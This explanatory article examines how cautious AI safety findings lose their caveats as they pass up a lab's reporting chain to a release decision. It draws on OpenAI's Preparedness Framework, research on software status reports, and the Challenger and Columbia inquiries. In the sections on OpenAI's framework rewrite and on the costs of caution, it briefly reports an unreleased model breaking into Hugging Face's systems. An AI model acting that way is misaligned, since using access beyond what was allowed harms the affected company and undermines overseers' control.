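# How AI labs can keep safety reports from growing more optimistic before a release decision

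## How a safety report reaches the people who approve a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable that exist at the time. The companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it. An executive then makes a go/no-go decision about whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model. That executive usually has not run the tests or read the raw results. Instead, the executive receives a summary, often one based on other summaries. A cautious finding can become a confident one as it is summarized, even though nobody has learned anything new, and this change can be called optimism drift.

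Most of the large labs have set out this process in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for, which safeguards they require and who decides. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which safeguards become mandatory. A slightly different group of nine sets conditions for halting a release.

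A safeguard is any protection that makes the harm less likely, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, limiting who gets access, or guarding the model's files against theft. Some risk always remains after the safeguards are in place. This is called residual risk, and somebody has to accept it.

### From test scores to a decision at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes how test results lead to a release decision. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing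 risk and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

The reporting process begins with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Testers cannot watch a model help to build a real weapon, so they measure its performance on substitute tasks. The biological tests, for instance, cover five stages from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers use a variant of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings, because a determined attacker would look for the same thing. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. The tests reduce the model's behaviour to a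 set of scores, which staff compare with levels set in advance. Before anyone has written a report, staff have therefore already judged that the substitute tasks track the real danger.

Staff then put the scores into a Capabilities Report, together with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". The report therefore has a place for caveats, but only those that the person compiling it thinks are noteworthy. OpenAI's framework does not specify which staff compile the report. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

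The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews safety evidence and makes recommendations to leadership. Its members can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower and more expensive work such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were, so the scores alone do not decide it. In a case from August 2026, described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), test results and expert assessments of Astra, a model then in preparation, together led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The result is a category, so a model that fell just short of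 High gets the same label as one that fell far short.

Protections travel in a second document, the Safeguards Report. OpenAI wants four things in it:

- the ways in which severe harm could come about from this particular release, each matched to the safeguards against it
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of the information

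The third item hides a lot of uncertainty. The report's writers have to judge that their list of routes to harm is complete enough, and that a monitor which caught the company's own testers will also catch people outside the company. The report also covers *planned* safeguards, so they may be judging protections that nobody has yet run at full scale. Doubts belong in the fourth item, but someone also has to decide which limitations are notable.

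The SAG reads the two long reports together, considers how much risk other companies' models already pose, and condenses the reports into a recommendation with reasons. It can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". It can also ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI says the SAG will try to keep any further demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which is reasonable for a company that ships products but also mildly favors release.

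That recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the go/no-go decision with oversight from a board committee. Evaluators and advisers estimate the remaining risk, while the executive decides whether the company will accept it.

The public sees a further condensed account in the system card, which a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models at the High level in both biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI's summary says it put in place tailored safeguards "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". This repeats the SAG's standard for approval almost word for word. The details come later in the card, so a reader who stops at the summary doesn't see the supporting evidence.

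### Whether the 2025 version still applies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to govern release decisions as of early December 2026, though OpenAI has said that the framework will change. In May 2026 the company published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. The new document sets a lower threshold than the older framework for the harms it covers (more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, and the new document refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on a release.

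OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework that summer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to the finding about Astra and to a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI used softer wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the Critical cyber threshold, and its link for the framework led to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still organises its preparedness assessment by tracked categories and by High and Critical levels.

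This is slightly at odds with the 2025 text, in which OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update, and OpenAI (2026) then released it broadly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should also be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and says that the company is working on a framework for this. If this becomes a requirement, reports will go up the organisation before training decisions as well as before releases.

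### What optimism drift is

Optimism drift is the strengthening of a favourable readiness judgment as it moves up an organisation without new evidence to justify it. An invented example, not taken from any lab, follows one sentence through four levels:

1. The evaluator's notes: "We found no failures in 200 attempts, but tested only two attack types."
2. The safeguards report: "We found no failures in 200 attempts across the attack types tested."
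3. The advisory group's recommendation: "Testing found no failures in the safeguards."
4. The executive's briefing: "Safeguards are robust."

Each of these edits is defensible on its own. The second sentence is true but leaves out how few attack types there were. The third is also true if you remember that it refers to particular testing, but it omits the number of attempts and describes the safeguards instead of the attempts. Only the fourth makes a claim that the tests cannot support. In OpenAI's framework, "robustness" means that malicious users *cannot* get the dangerous help out of the model, whatever they try.

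The briefing rules out possibilities that the evaluator's sentence leaves open. If the 200 attempts were independent and typical of what attackers would do with those two methods, a safeguard that failed 1.5% of the time would still block all 200 about one time in twenty. Under the same assumptions, even with a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who tried 500 times would have a more than 99% chance of getting through at least once. The 200 attempts also provide no estimate of the failure rate for attack types that nobody tried.

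Drift differs from optimism bias, which is one person's sincere tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence warrants. An evaluator with that bias would be too optimistic even if she reported straight to the chief executive. Drift requires layers between the evaluator and the person who decides, and it can happen even when everyone in the chain is level-headed and only shortens what the last person wrote. A few optimists in the chain will speed it up.

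Deliberate misrepresentation differs from optimism and drift because the reporter knows the report is misleading. Researchers who study large projects call it strategic misrepresentation. For example, a manager might know that a safeguard failed a test and leave the failure out to protect a launch date. In principle, asking each person in private could distinguish the cases. An optimist would repeat the report's favourable assessment, while a strategic manager who answered candidly would give a worse one. If there has been only drift, the evaluator would still mention the two attack types, the executive would sincerely believe that the safeguards are robust, and nobody would have lied. Real organisations will mix all of these, and a manager under deadline may be partly aware of which caveat would cause trouble. It is often impossible to tell from the documents alone which occurred, so it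 is useful to have a term that describes how the judgment changed without assuming a motive.

A firmer claim is justified, though, when confidence has risen because someone did more work. If the evaluators had come back with 5,000 attempts across twenty attack types, the executive's briefing should have sounded different. OpenAI's statements about Astra show a legitimate change of this sort. On 7 August the company could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, and on 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it believed that the model was. OpenAI had become more confident of a danger, but readers can check growing confidence in a model's safety the same way, by comparing the two versions of the claim and asking what anyone learned in between.

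### Why the error matters more in one direction

Reports can also become too pessimistic, and an organisation that held back every model over a vague worry would be making bad decisions too. But a wrong decision to release is harder to reverse than a wrong decision to hold back. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it threatens would be immediate or impossible to remedy. If a lab has published a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies. It can switch off a model that it hosts itself, but that does not recover data attackers have already stolen. If the executive wrongly holds a model back, it is still on the company's servers, and the executive can reverse the decision the following week.

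A wrong "no-go" is not free, however. Time and revenue go, and users lose whatever the model would have done for them, including the people who would have used its cyber skills to find and fix flaws in their own systems. OpenAI's August statement gives a sense of what caution costs. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Nor does holding a model back remove all danger, since the model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased one. Monitoring was not running on it because, in chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what it could do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. (An underestimate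 like that can exist at the bottom of the chain before any report has climbed it, so it is not by itself a case of optimism drift.)

Even a small chance of severe harm can justify delaying a release. Let *p* be the chance that releasing now leads to a severe harm that further work would have prevented, *H* the cost of that harm, and *D* the cost of a needless delay. Releasing now has the lower expected cost only if *pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which simplifies to *p* < *D*/(*D* + *H*). If *H* is $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and *D* is an invented $200 million, then delaying has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above about 0.1%.

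Suppose the evidence supports a chance of 1%, but the report that reaches the executive gives 0.05%. The executive releases, accepting an expected loss of $2 billion to avoid an expected delay cost of $198 million, so the mistake costs about $1.8 billion. If instead the evidence supports 0.05% and the report gives 1%, the executive waits, spending about $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, so the mistake costs about $100 million. The optimistic error is about eighteen times as expensive, even though both reports are wrong by a factor of twenty.

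Nobody knows *p* this precisely, and the ratio changes with the figures. It would shrink if a competitor were about to release a similar model with weaker protections, because the delay would then prevent less harm. But when *H* is much larger than *D*, it makes sense to treat doubt as a reason for caution. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has sometimes done this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. An executive can follow that policy only if the report they read still includes the doubt.

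## Why warnings weaken in project status reports

Most of what researchers know about optimism drift comes from studies of ordinary software projects. Since the late 1990s, a fairly small group of business-school researchers has studied why executives so often learn too late that a large IT project is in trouble. One of their standard examples is CONFIRM, a reservation system that Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and a fourth partner tried to build together. The project failed at a cost of $125 million, and senior managers blamed employees for not telling them its true status.

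Project managers usually write status reports that compare the work with its schedule, budget and planned functions, and they often summarize the result as green, yellow or red. Executives depend on these reports much as the executive at an AI lab depends on a safety summary.

### Reluctance to deliver bad news

People dislike delivering bad news even when it isn't their fault. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to rule out obvious explanations, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger before or a reward or punishment the messenger expected. Later researchers have found the effect often enough that *Breaking Good and Bad News* (Dibble and Levine, 2010) calls it robust.

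Reluctance to pass on bad news isn't universal, though. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a test in which experimenters "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, finders returned more of the cards with good news than with bad, except in Madrid. Someone who picks up a stranger's postcard has no career at stake, so career risk can't explain the reluctance in the other four cities.

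*It's More Than Self-Presentation* suggests that people hesitate to deliver bad news more from a private fear of distressing the recipient than from a wish to look good. In an experiment with 309 people, messengers were most reluctant when the news was bad, whether they delivered it face to face, by text message or by email. If so, some reluctance would remain even if a lab removed every penalty for bad news. But telling a vice-president that a safeguard failed is very different from telling a stranger about a personal misfortune, and this kind of reluctance probably explains softened wording better than missing test results.

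### Depending on the person who reads the report

Inside a company, people who report bad news usually have something to lose. In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), Keil, Smith and colleagues drew together 14 studies that one or more of them had worked on over 15 years. In one survey, the executive's power over a project manager's future career strongly predicted whether the manager made reports look better than they should. In another, of about 250 people on state government projects, those who were more ambitious about their careers or more willing to take risks were more likely to misreport. Project managers also said they would be less willing to be truthful about a project that a senior executive had repeatedly championed. One interviewee called reporting against such a project "career suicide". Another was let go after writing many critical reports.

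Funding can create the same dependence. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, a long field study the same four researchers published that year, examined projects in one US state's government. The state controller could release funds for a major IT project only while an oversight board kept certifying it. The board therefore needed candid reports from people who could lose their project's funding by being candid.

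People also hold back bad news because they hope to fix the problem first. In one of the 14 studies, employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought they were responsible for it, or if they thought there was still time to fix it. A manager who expects to fix something by Friday may sincerely see no reason to alarm anyone on Tuesday. Someone writing OpenAI's Safeguards Report could reason the same way and list a safeguard that failed its test as a planned one.

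### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

A warning can weaken even when everyone is willing to deliver it. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958), a founding book of organisation theory, describes a process it calls uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person cannot see how shaky the evidence was and so treats the conclusion as a fact, perhaps combining it with others that arrived in the same way. No large organisation can do without this process, because its chief executive does not have time to read every test transcript.

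The economist Anthony Downs (1964) proposed in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials inevitably distort what they pass upwards, and that under many common conditions the distortions "tend to become cumulative rather than self-correcting" as the number of levels grows. The people at the top may then receive a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs derived these hypotheses from a theory of self-interest, and the paper contains no data on them. It is mainly about organisations whose output no market evaluates, but Downs allowed that one department of a profit-making company can be like this. A lab's safety team seems to qualify, since customers don't buy its reports.

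Warnings can weaken even without self-interest. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) paraphrases another of Downs's points, that if many officials each condense a message a little before passing it on, the final message will differ greatly from the original. Software developers call the result "green shifting." According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, written reports get greener the more political filters they pass through.

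Uncertainty absorption on its own makes a judgment firmer, whichever way it leans, so "we have some worries about this safeguard" could become "this safeguard is broken". Whether condensing makes a report more *favourable* depends on what the evaluators first wrote. In the invented example of 200 attempts, the evaluator's note was a favourable finding with its doubts attached as qualifications, and people cut qualifications when they need a shorter document.

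Readers may encourage this too. *Investigating Intentional Distortions in Software Cost Estimation* (Magazinius, Börjesson and Feldt, 2011) cites earlier research in which software professionals estimated how long a job would take, using ranges too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty. Project managers rewarded the people who gave these narrow ranges anyway.

### How often status reports mislead

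A status report can be wrong even if nobody slants it, so Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, modelled reporting in two stages. First the project manager judges the project's status, and may misjudge it. Then the manager reports that judgment, and may make the project look better or worse than he or she believes it to be. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2002) calls the first problem "error", the second "bias" and the two combined "distortion".

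Suppose a project is really red, but its manager sincerely thinks it is yellow and reports green. The manager's mistaken belief is error, and reporting a better status than the manager believes is bias. Together they leave the executive two colours away from the truth. In the *Framework* article's probabilistic model, distortion could open very large gaps between true and reported status, and the amount of bias heavily influenced their size. These results depend on the model's input probabilities, which the article left for later studies to estimate from real projects.

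The distinction is useful for AI labs because the two problems need different remedies. Better tests reduce error, but they do little to stop a manager from reading accurate results and writing a more optimistic summary. When a report passes through several managers, each one can make it more optimistic.

*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) gives the best-known estimate of bias. In its study of 56 experienced software project managers, about 60% of reports were biased, and optimistic bias was more than twice as common as pessimistic bias. On those figures, a little over 40% of all reports were too optimistic and a little under 20% were too pessimistic.

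The 60% is an informed guess, not the result of comparing reports with the projects they described. *Pitfalls* can suggest such a comparison, since it says that the researchers "reviewed the records" of the 56 managers. But the same researchers' field study describes the figure as the output of a simulation model, which drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and on the 56 managers, and limits it to high-risk projects. The field study also says, seven years after one of the researchers co-authored the estimate, that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown. Other work supports the direction of the bias more than it supports the percentage.

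In a much larger survey in 2009, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith asked 561 project managers about selective reporting, in which managers slant reports to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Optimistic slanting lowered the quality of reporting, and better reporting was associated with better project performance. Keil and colleagues note that the executive's power and communication, and the manager's trust in the executive, all influenced misreporting. The executive's familiarity with software development also influenced it, but only indirectly.

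Project success may lead to honest reporting rather than result from it, because the manager of a healthy project has less to hide. The respondents might also have remembered their successful projects as honest ones. An earlier paper, *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005), partly addresses these concerns. It surveyed people who send status reports and, separately, people who receive them, and found the link between reporting and project success in both groups. But both surveys measured people's opinions of their projects, and the 2005 and 2009 papers have the same three authors, so this is a weaker replication than one from an unconnected team would be.

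*Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009) surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on new systems in government agencies. Respondents were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important and short of controls. The study also examined how structured a project was, but did not list that among the influences it found. Indexes disagree about who wrote the paper, and one credits Thompson, Iacovou and Smith, so it may not be independent evidence either. A frontier model release is large and important, but whether it is short of controls depends on the lab.

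But controls don't always help. In the field study, the group's closest look at live projects, researchers spent ten months studying nine projects in six agencies and held 118 interviews with 95 people. All nine projects answered to the state's oversight board, which rated eight of them green when the researchers chose them. The researchers found some misreporting in all but one of the nine projects.

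Some of it was plainly false, as when one team reported unfinished work as finished. A lot of it was closer to omission:

- One team answered only the questions the auditors asked and volunteered nothing, which its members called "self-censoring".
- A second met its deadlines by cutting functions from each release and did not explain the cuts in its status reports.
- A third reported its delays but gave no reasons, and the state paid out half of the supplier's budget for a tenth of the functions.

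An executive who read these reports could have believed nearly every sentence and still been badly misled.

The auditing seems to have made matters worse on several projects. Teams that felt unfairly scrutinised became more guarded, and the auditors took this for deceit or incompetence and scrutinised them harder. On the one project with no misreporting, the team and the auditors had spent time agreeing on what the reports should contain. That is only one case, but such a conversation takes very little effort.

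The researchers picked the nine projects for variety, so the figure of eight out of nine is not an estimate of how common misreporting is elsewhere. The oversight board also sponsored the research, although the findings are unflattering to it.

The strongest contrary evidence is about forecasts. Magazinius, Börjesson and Feldt interviewed 15 people at six large companies with operations in Sweden and found that staff deliberately distort cost estimates upwards or downwards, depending on the context and who is involved. Earlier surveys that they review suggest that people who want a project approved lower the estimate, while people who will have to work within it pad it. So people distort information in whichever direction suits their needs, and it doesn't always become more optimistic as it moves up an organisation. Close to a launch date, they will usually need to report that the project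 is ready, but a safety team that is asking for more staff might have reason to make a danger sound worse.

### Executives who hear the warning and discount it

Warnings do sometimes reach senior officials. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, failed badly when it opened in October 2013. The *Pitfalls* article recounts that an outside consulting firm had reportedly given a clear warning in late March, and that some high-ranking White House officials heard about it in April.

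Researchers call this the deaf effect. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), a doctoral dissertation, describes decision-makers who judge a warning irrelevant, overrule it and carry on. They did so more often when they had an illusion of control over the project or saw their surroundings as highly political. The *Pitfalls* article describes an experiment in which 60 students evaluated a negative report along with information about the messenger. The messenger's credibility greatly influenced whether they thought the message was relevant. A follow-up found that decision-makers were more likely to ignore people with no official role in reporting problems.

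On this evidence, a finding from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should carry more weight with an executive than the same finding from a single evaluator. But an official role doesn't guarantee that executives will take a finding seriously. Many of the auditors the researchers interviewed said that executives played down or ignored their reports. This also weakens later reports, because employees who see a colleague's warning ignored have less reason to write their own.

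Executives are sometimes right to overrule a warning. They hear many warnings, some of which are wrong, and a company that stopped for each one would release nothing. These studies mostly examined projects after they had failed, where the warning had turned out to be right, so they provide much less evidence about how often executives were right to ignore one.

### Whether people report safety problems more readily

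Nearly all of this research concerns software that was late, over budget or badly built, and it predates frontier AI. People might be more honest about safety problems. *The effect of IT failure impact and personal morality* (2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who judged a failure's impact to be greater were more inclined to think that someone ought to report it, which made them more willing to report it themselves. Personal morality mattered at every step. A person's general willingness to communicate made no difference, so hiring more talkative people may not solve the problem.

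Someone who believes that a model could help an attacker kill thousands of people presumably feels this pull to speak up more strongly than someone whose payroll system is three weeks late. But participants in experiments like this one say what they would do on an imaginary project, so they risk nothing by saying they would report a problem. The respondents in the survey of 91 professionals were describing their own work, and they were *more* inclined to slant their reports on important projects. A failure in a frontier release could do great harm, and the release also matters enormously to the company. None of these studies tests which influence is stronger when both are present.

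Reports may also be less honest about safety than about schedules and budgets, because safety staff may be less likely to expect to be proved wrong soon and so have less motive to be accurate. If a manager reports green and the product isn't finished, everyone will know on launch day. A model with a 1% chance of enabling a disaster will probably look fine for months, and the manager who softened the warning will seem to have had good judgment.

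### How quickly warnings disappear

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a few levels of management can weaken warnings. Suppose that 20% of the releases a lab considers are not ready, and that evaluators write a warning about every one of them. Each warning passes through three levels of management. At each level, there is a 30% chance that somebody softens it so much that the next reader thinks the release is ready.

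A warning gets through each level with probability 0.7, so it gets through all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Out of 1,000 releases, 200 are not ready, and the executive receives warnings for roughly 69 of them. The other 131 are reported as ready, along with the 800 that are ready, so about 14% of the roughly 931 releases reported as ready are not.

The executive began with a 20% chance that any given release was not ready. After all that testing and reporting, a "ready" has lowered the figure only to 14%, although the evaluators never made a mistake. The number of levels changes the result as follows:

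| Levels between evaluator and executive | Warnings that arrive | Releases reported as ready that are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 7% |
| 2 | 49% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 14% |
| 4 | 24% | 16% |
| 5 | 17% | 17% |

The first level does the most damage. The last column cannot rise above 20%, the point at which the reports carry no information. An executive who discounts three warnings in ten has the same effect as one more level of management. Making each level more careful also helps, but for 95% of warnings to get through three levels unsoftened, each level would have to soften fewer than one in fifty.

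The 0.3 does not come from a study, and some of the other assumptions are too optimistic while others are too pessimistic. Real evaluators miss some releases that are not ready, and if they caught only 80% of them, the 14% would become about 15%. The calculation also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm, that no one higher up restores a softened warning, and that a warning has only one route to the top. A second route, such as a direct channel to the executive, would let more warnings through.

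The least realistic assumption is that the levels act independently. In practice, the same launch date puts pressure on everyone in the chain. Suppose half of all releases are under heavy pressure and each level softens a warning about them with probability 0.6, while nobody softens warnings about the other half. The average probability is still 0.3, and more warnings get through overall, about 53%. But only 6% of warnings about the releases under pressure get through, and about 19% of those releases reported as ready are not, so the executive learns almost nothing from a "ready" on the releases the company most wants to ship.

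## How summaries lose their caveats before high-stakes decisions

The probabilities in that calculation are invented because outsiders can rarely follow a real warning from one level of an organisation to the next. Official inquiries are an exception, because after a disaster investigators can collect the slides, minutes and emails and question the people who handled them. Inquiries into two lost space shuttles and into British intelligence on Iraqi weapons all found plainly stated caveats that later readers never saw.

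### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned the night before that the O-rings might not seal in the cold.

NASA approved each launch through a chain of reviews. Contractors at Level IV certified their hardware to NASA's project managers at Level III, who certified it to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Level II. Jesse Moore, a senior official at headquarters, chaired the final review at Level I. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the O-ring problem had disappeared from these reviews well before the night before the launch. In July 1985, engineers found that a primary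 seal had failed on an earlier flight, and NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers, and the paperwork from Challenger's readiness reviews, though several inches thick, did not mention the O-rings.

After the accident, Aldrich went back through the older reviews. An early one gave figures for the O-ring erosion and recorded limited concern. Another, in early 1985, referred to those figures. Later reviews noted only that erosion had happened again and was not of concern. Mulloy's project also did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight.

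On 27 January, the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past the primary seals on that flight. Over the next few hours the engineers' warning changed as follows, in paraphrase:

1. Thiokol's engineers, at about 9 p.m.: "Do not launch with the O-rings below 53°F."
2. Thiokol's managers, at 11 p.m.: "The cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive. We recommend launching."
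3. Marshall's managers to William Lucas, the head of Marshall, at 5 a.m.: "Some people at Thiokol had a concern. We discussed it thoroughly and agreed that there was no problem."
4. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of Kennedy Space Center heard nothing.

Lucas learned that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F. But he also saw the company's signed approval, and he was not in the chain that approved launches. Mulloy had spoken to Aldrich, who was in that chain, at about 11:30 p.m. about rough seas where ships would recover the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings because, he testified, this was "a Level III issue that had been resolved". One commissioner replied that he would at least mention it to the pilot if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off.

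### Asking engineers to prove the danger

No one had to misstate the evidence for Thiokol to reverse its recommendation between 9 and 11 p.m. Robert Lund, its vice-president of engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

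Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Somebody on the call asked him to quantify his concern, and he didn't have the data to do it. The launch went ahead on inconclusive data that would have stopped it if Thiokol had needed to prove it was safe.

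The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. But Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him. He pointed instead to tests in which O-rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed, which he thought the engineers had not explained clearly earlier. Mulloy testified that the tests on damaged seals had all taken place at ambient temperature, so they were weak evidence against a warning about cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, offered a less accusing explanation, that people at NASA had gradually come to regard damaged seals as normal, though her account and the commission's could both be partly true.

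### Engineers' and managers' estimates of failure

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

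The estimates for the main engine alone did not become steadily more optimistic at each level. Engineers at Rocketdyne, who knew the engine best but worked for the company that built and sold it, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and the NASA managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

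The shuttle's 24 earlier safe flights, which managers often cited, are weak evidence for a failure rate as low as theirs. If the true chance of failure were 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, the shuttle would complete 24 flights in a row 79% of the time. At the managers' 1 in 100,000, it would do so almost every time. The safe record is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

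Feynman did not trace how managers arrived at a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 when engineers estimated 1 in 300, so his account shows that their estimates differed but not that a particular caveat was lost. The managers may never have started from the engineers' number. A NASA document stated that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether that meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

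Richard Feynman found a caveat that disappeared through a change of definition. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. In its argument for the shuttle's engines, NASA counted only a completely broken blade, so by that definition no engine had failed, and the cracks became a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem.

### Columbia, 2003

A large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during its launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry sixteen days later, and its crew of seven died.

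While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), earlier engineers had checked Crater only against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large, and the team thought it might be 640 times as large. Within its tested range, Crater usually predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers considered its estimates cautious, but nobody knew how accurate it was outside that range.

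The team put this caveat on a slide, but the slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which suggests that any error would be on the safe side. Only the last lines gave the two volumes and described the flight as "significantly outside of test database". Edward Tufte, an expert in presenting information, suggested in a critique the board printed that a better title would have called the models irrelevant.

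The engineers took 40 minutes to present their analysis at 7 a.m. on 24 January. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager who had heard it, summarized it in three minutes, without the slides, for the team running the mission. He told them there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. He described Crater as the official tool and did not mention that the foam was far outside its range. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether this was only a "turnaround issue", meaning repairs before the next flight, and McCormack agreed. The official minutes left out the debris strike.

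So Ham heard only a vague version of the caveat. "A lot of uncertainty" applies to almost any analysis, and it gives a busy chair nothing to follow up. If she had heard that nobody had tested the model on anything close to this size, she would have had an obvious next question.

Ham's team had also heard the conclusion before it heard the analysis. The night before the meeting, mission control emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry", and one manager reported a similar message to the team 25 minutes before McCormack spoke.

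The engineers left things out too. Their managers had refused their request for photographs of the wing in orbit, and the engineers dropped a slide that would have repeated it. They had to show that the photographs were mandatory, which was hard to do without seeing the wing. The board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof", seventeen years after Challenger. At another NASA centre, an engineer simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent his worst results only to his own managers and a few other engineers, but sent his favourable ones more widely.

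Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, restored one caveat. Two days after the meeting, he wrote to McCormack that Ham probably thought the unfinished analysis was complete. McCormack corrected this at the next meeting, but by then the remaining work had also found no danger.

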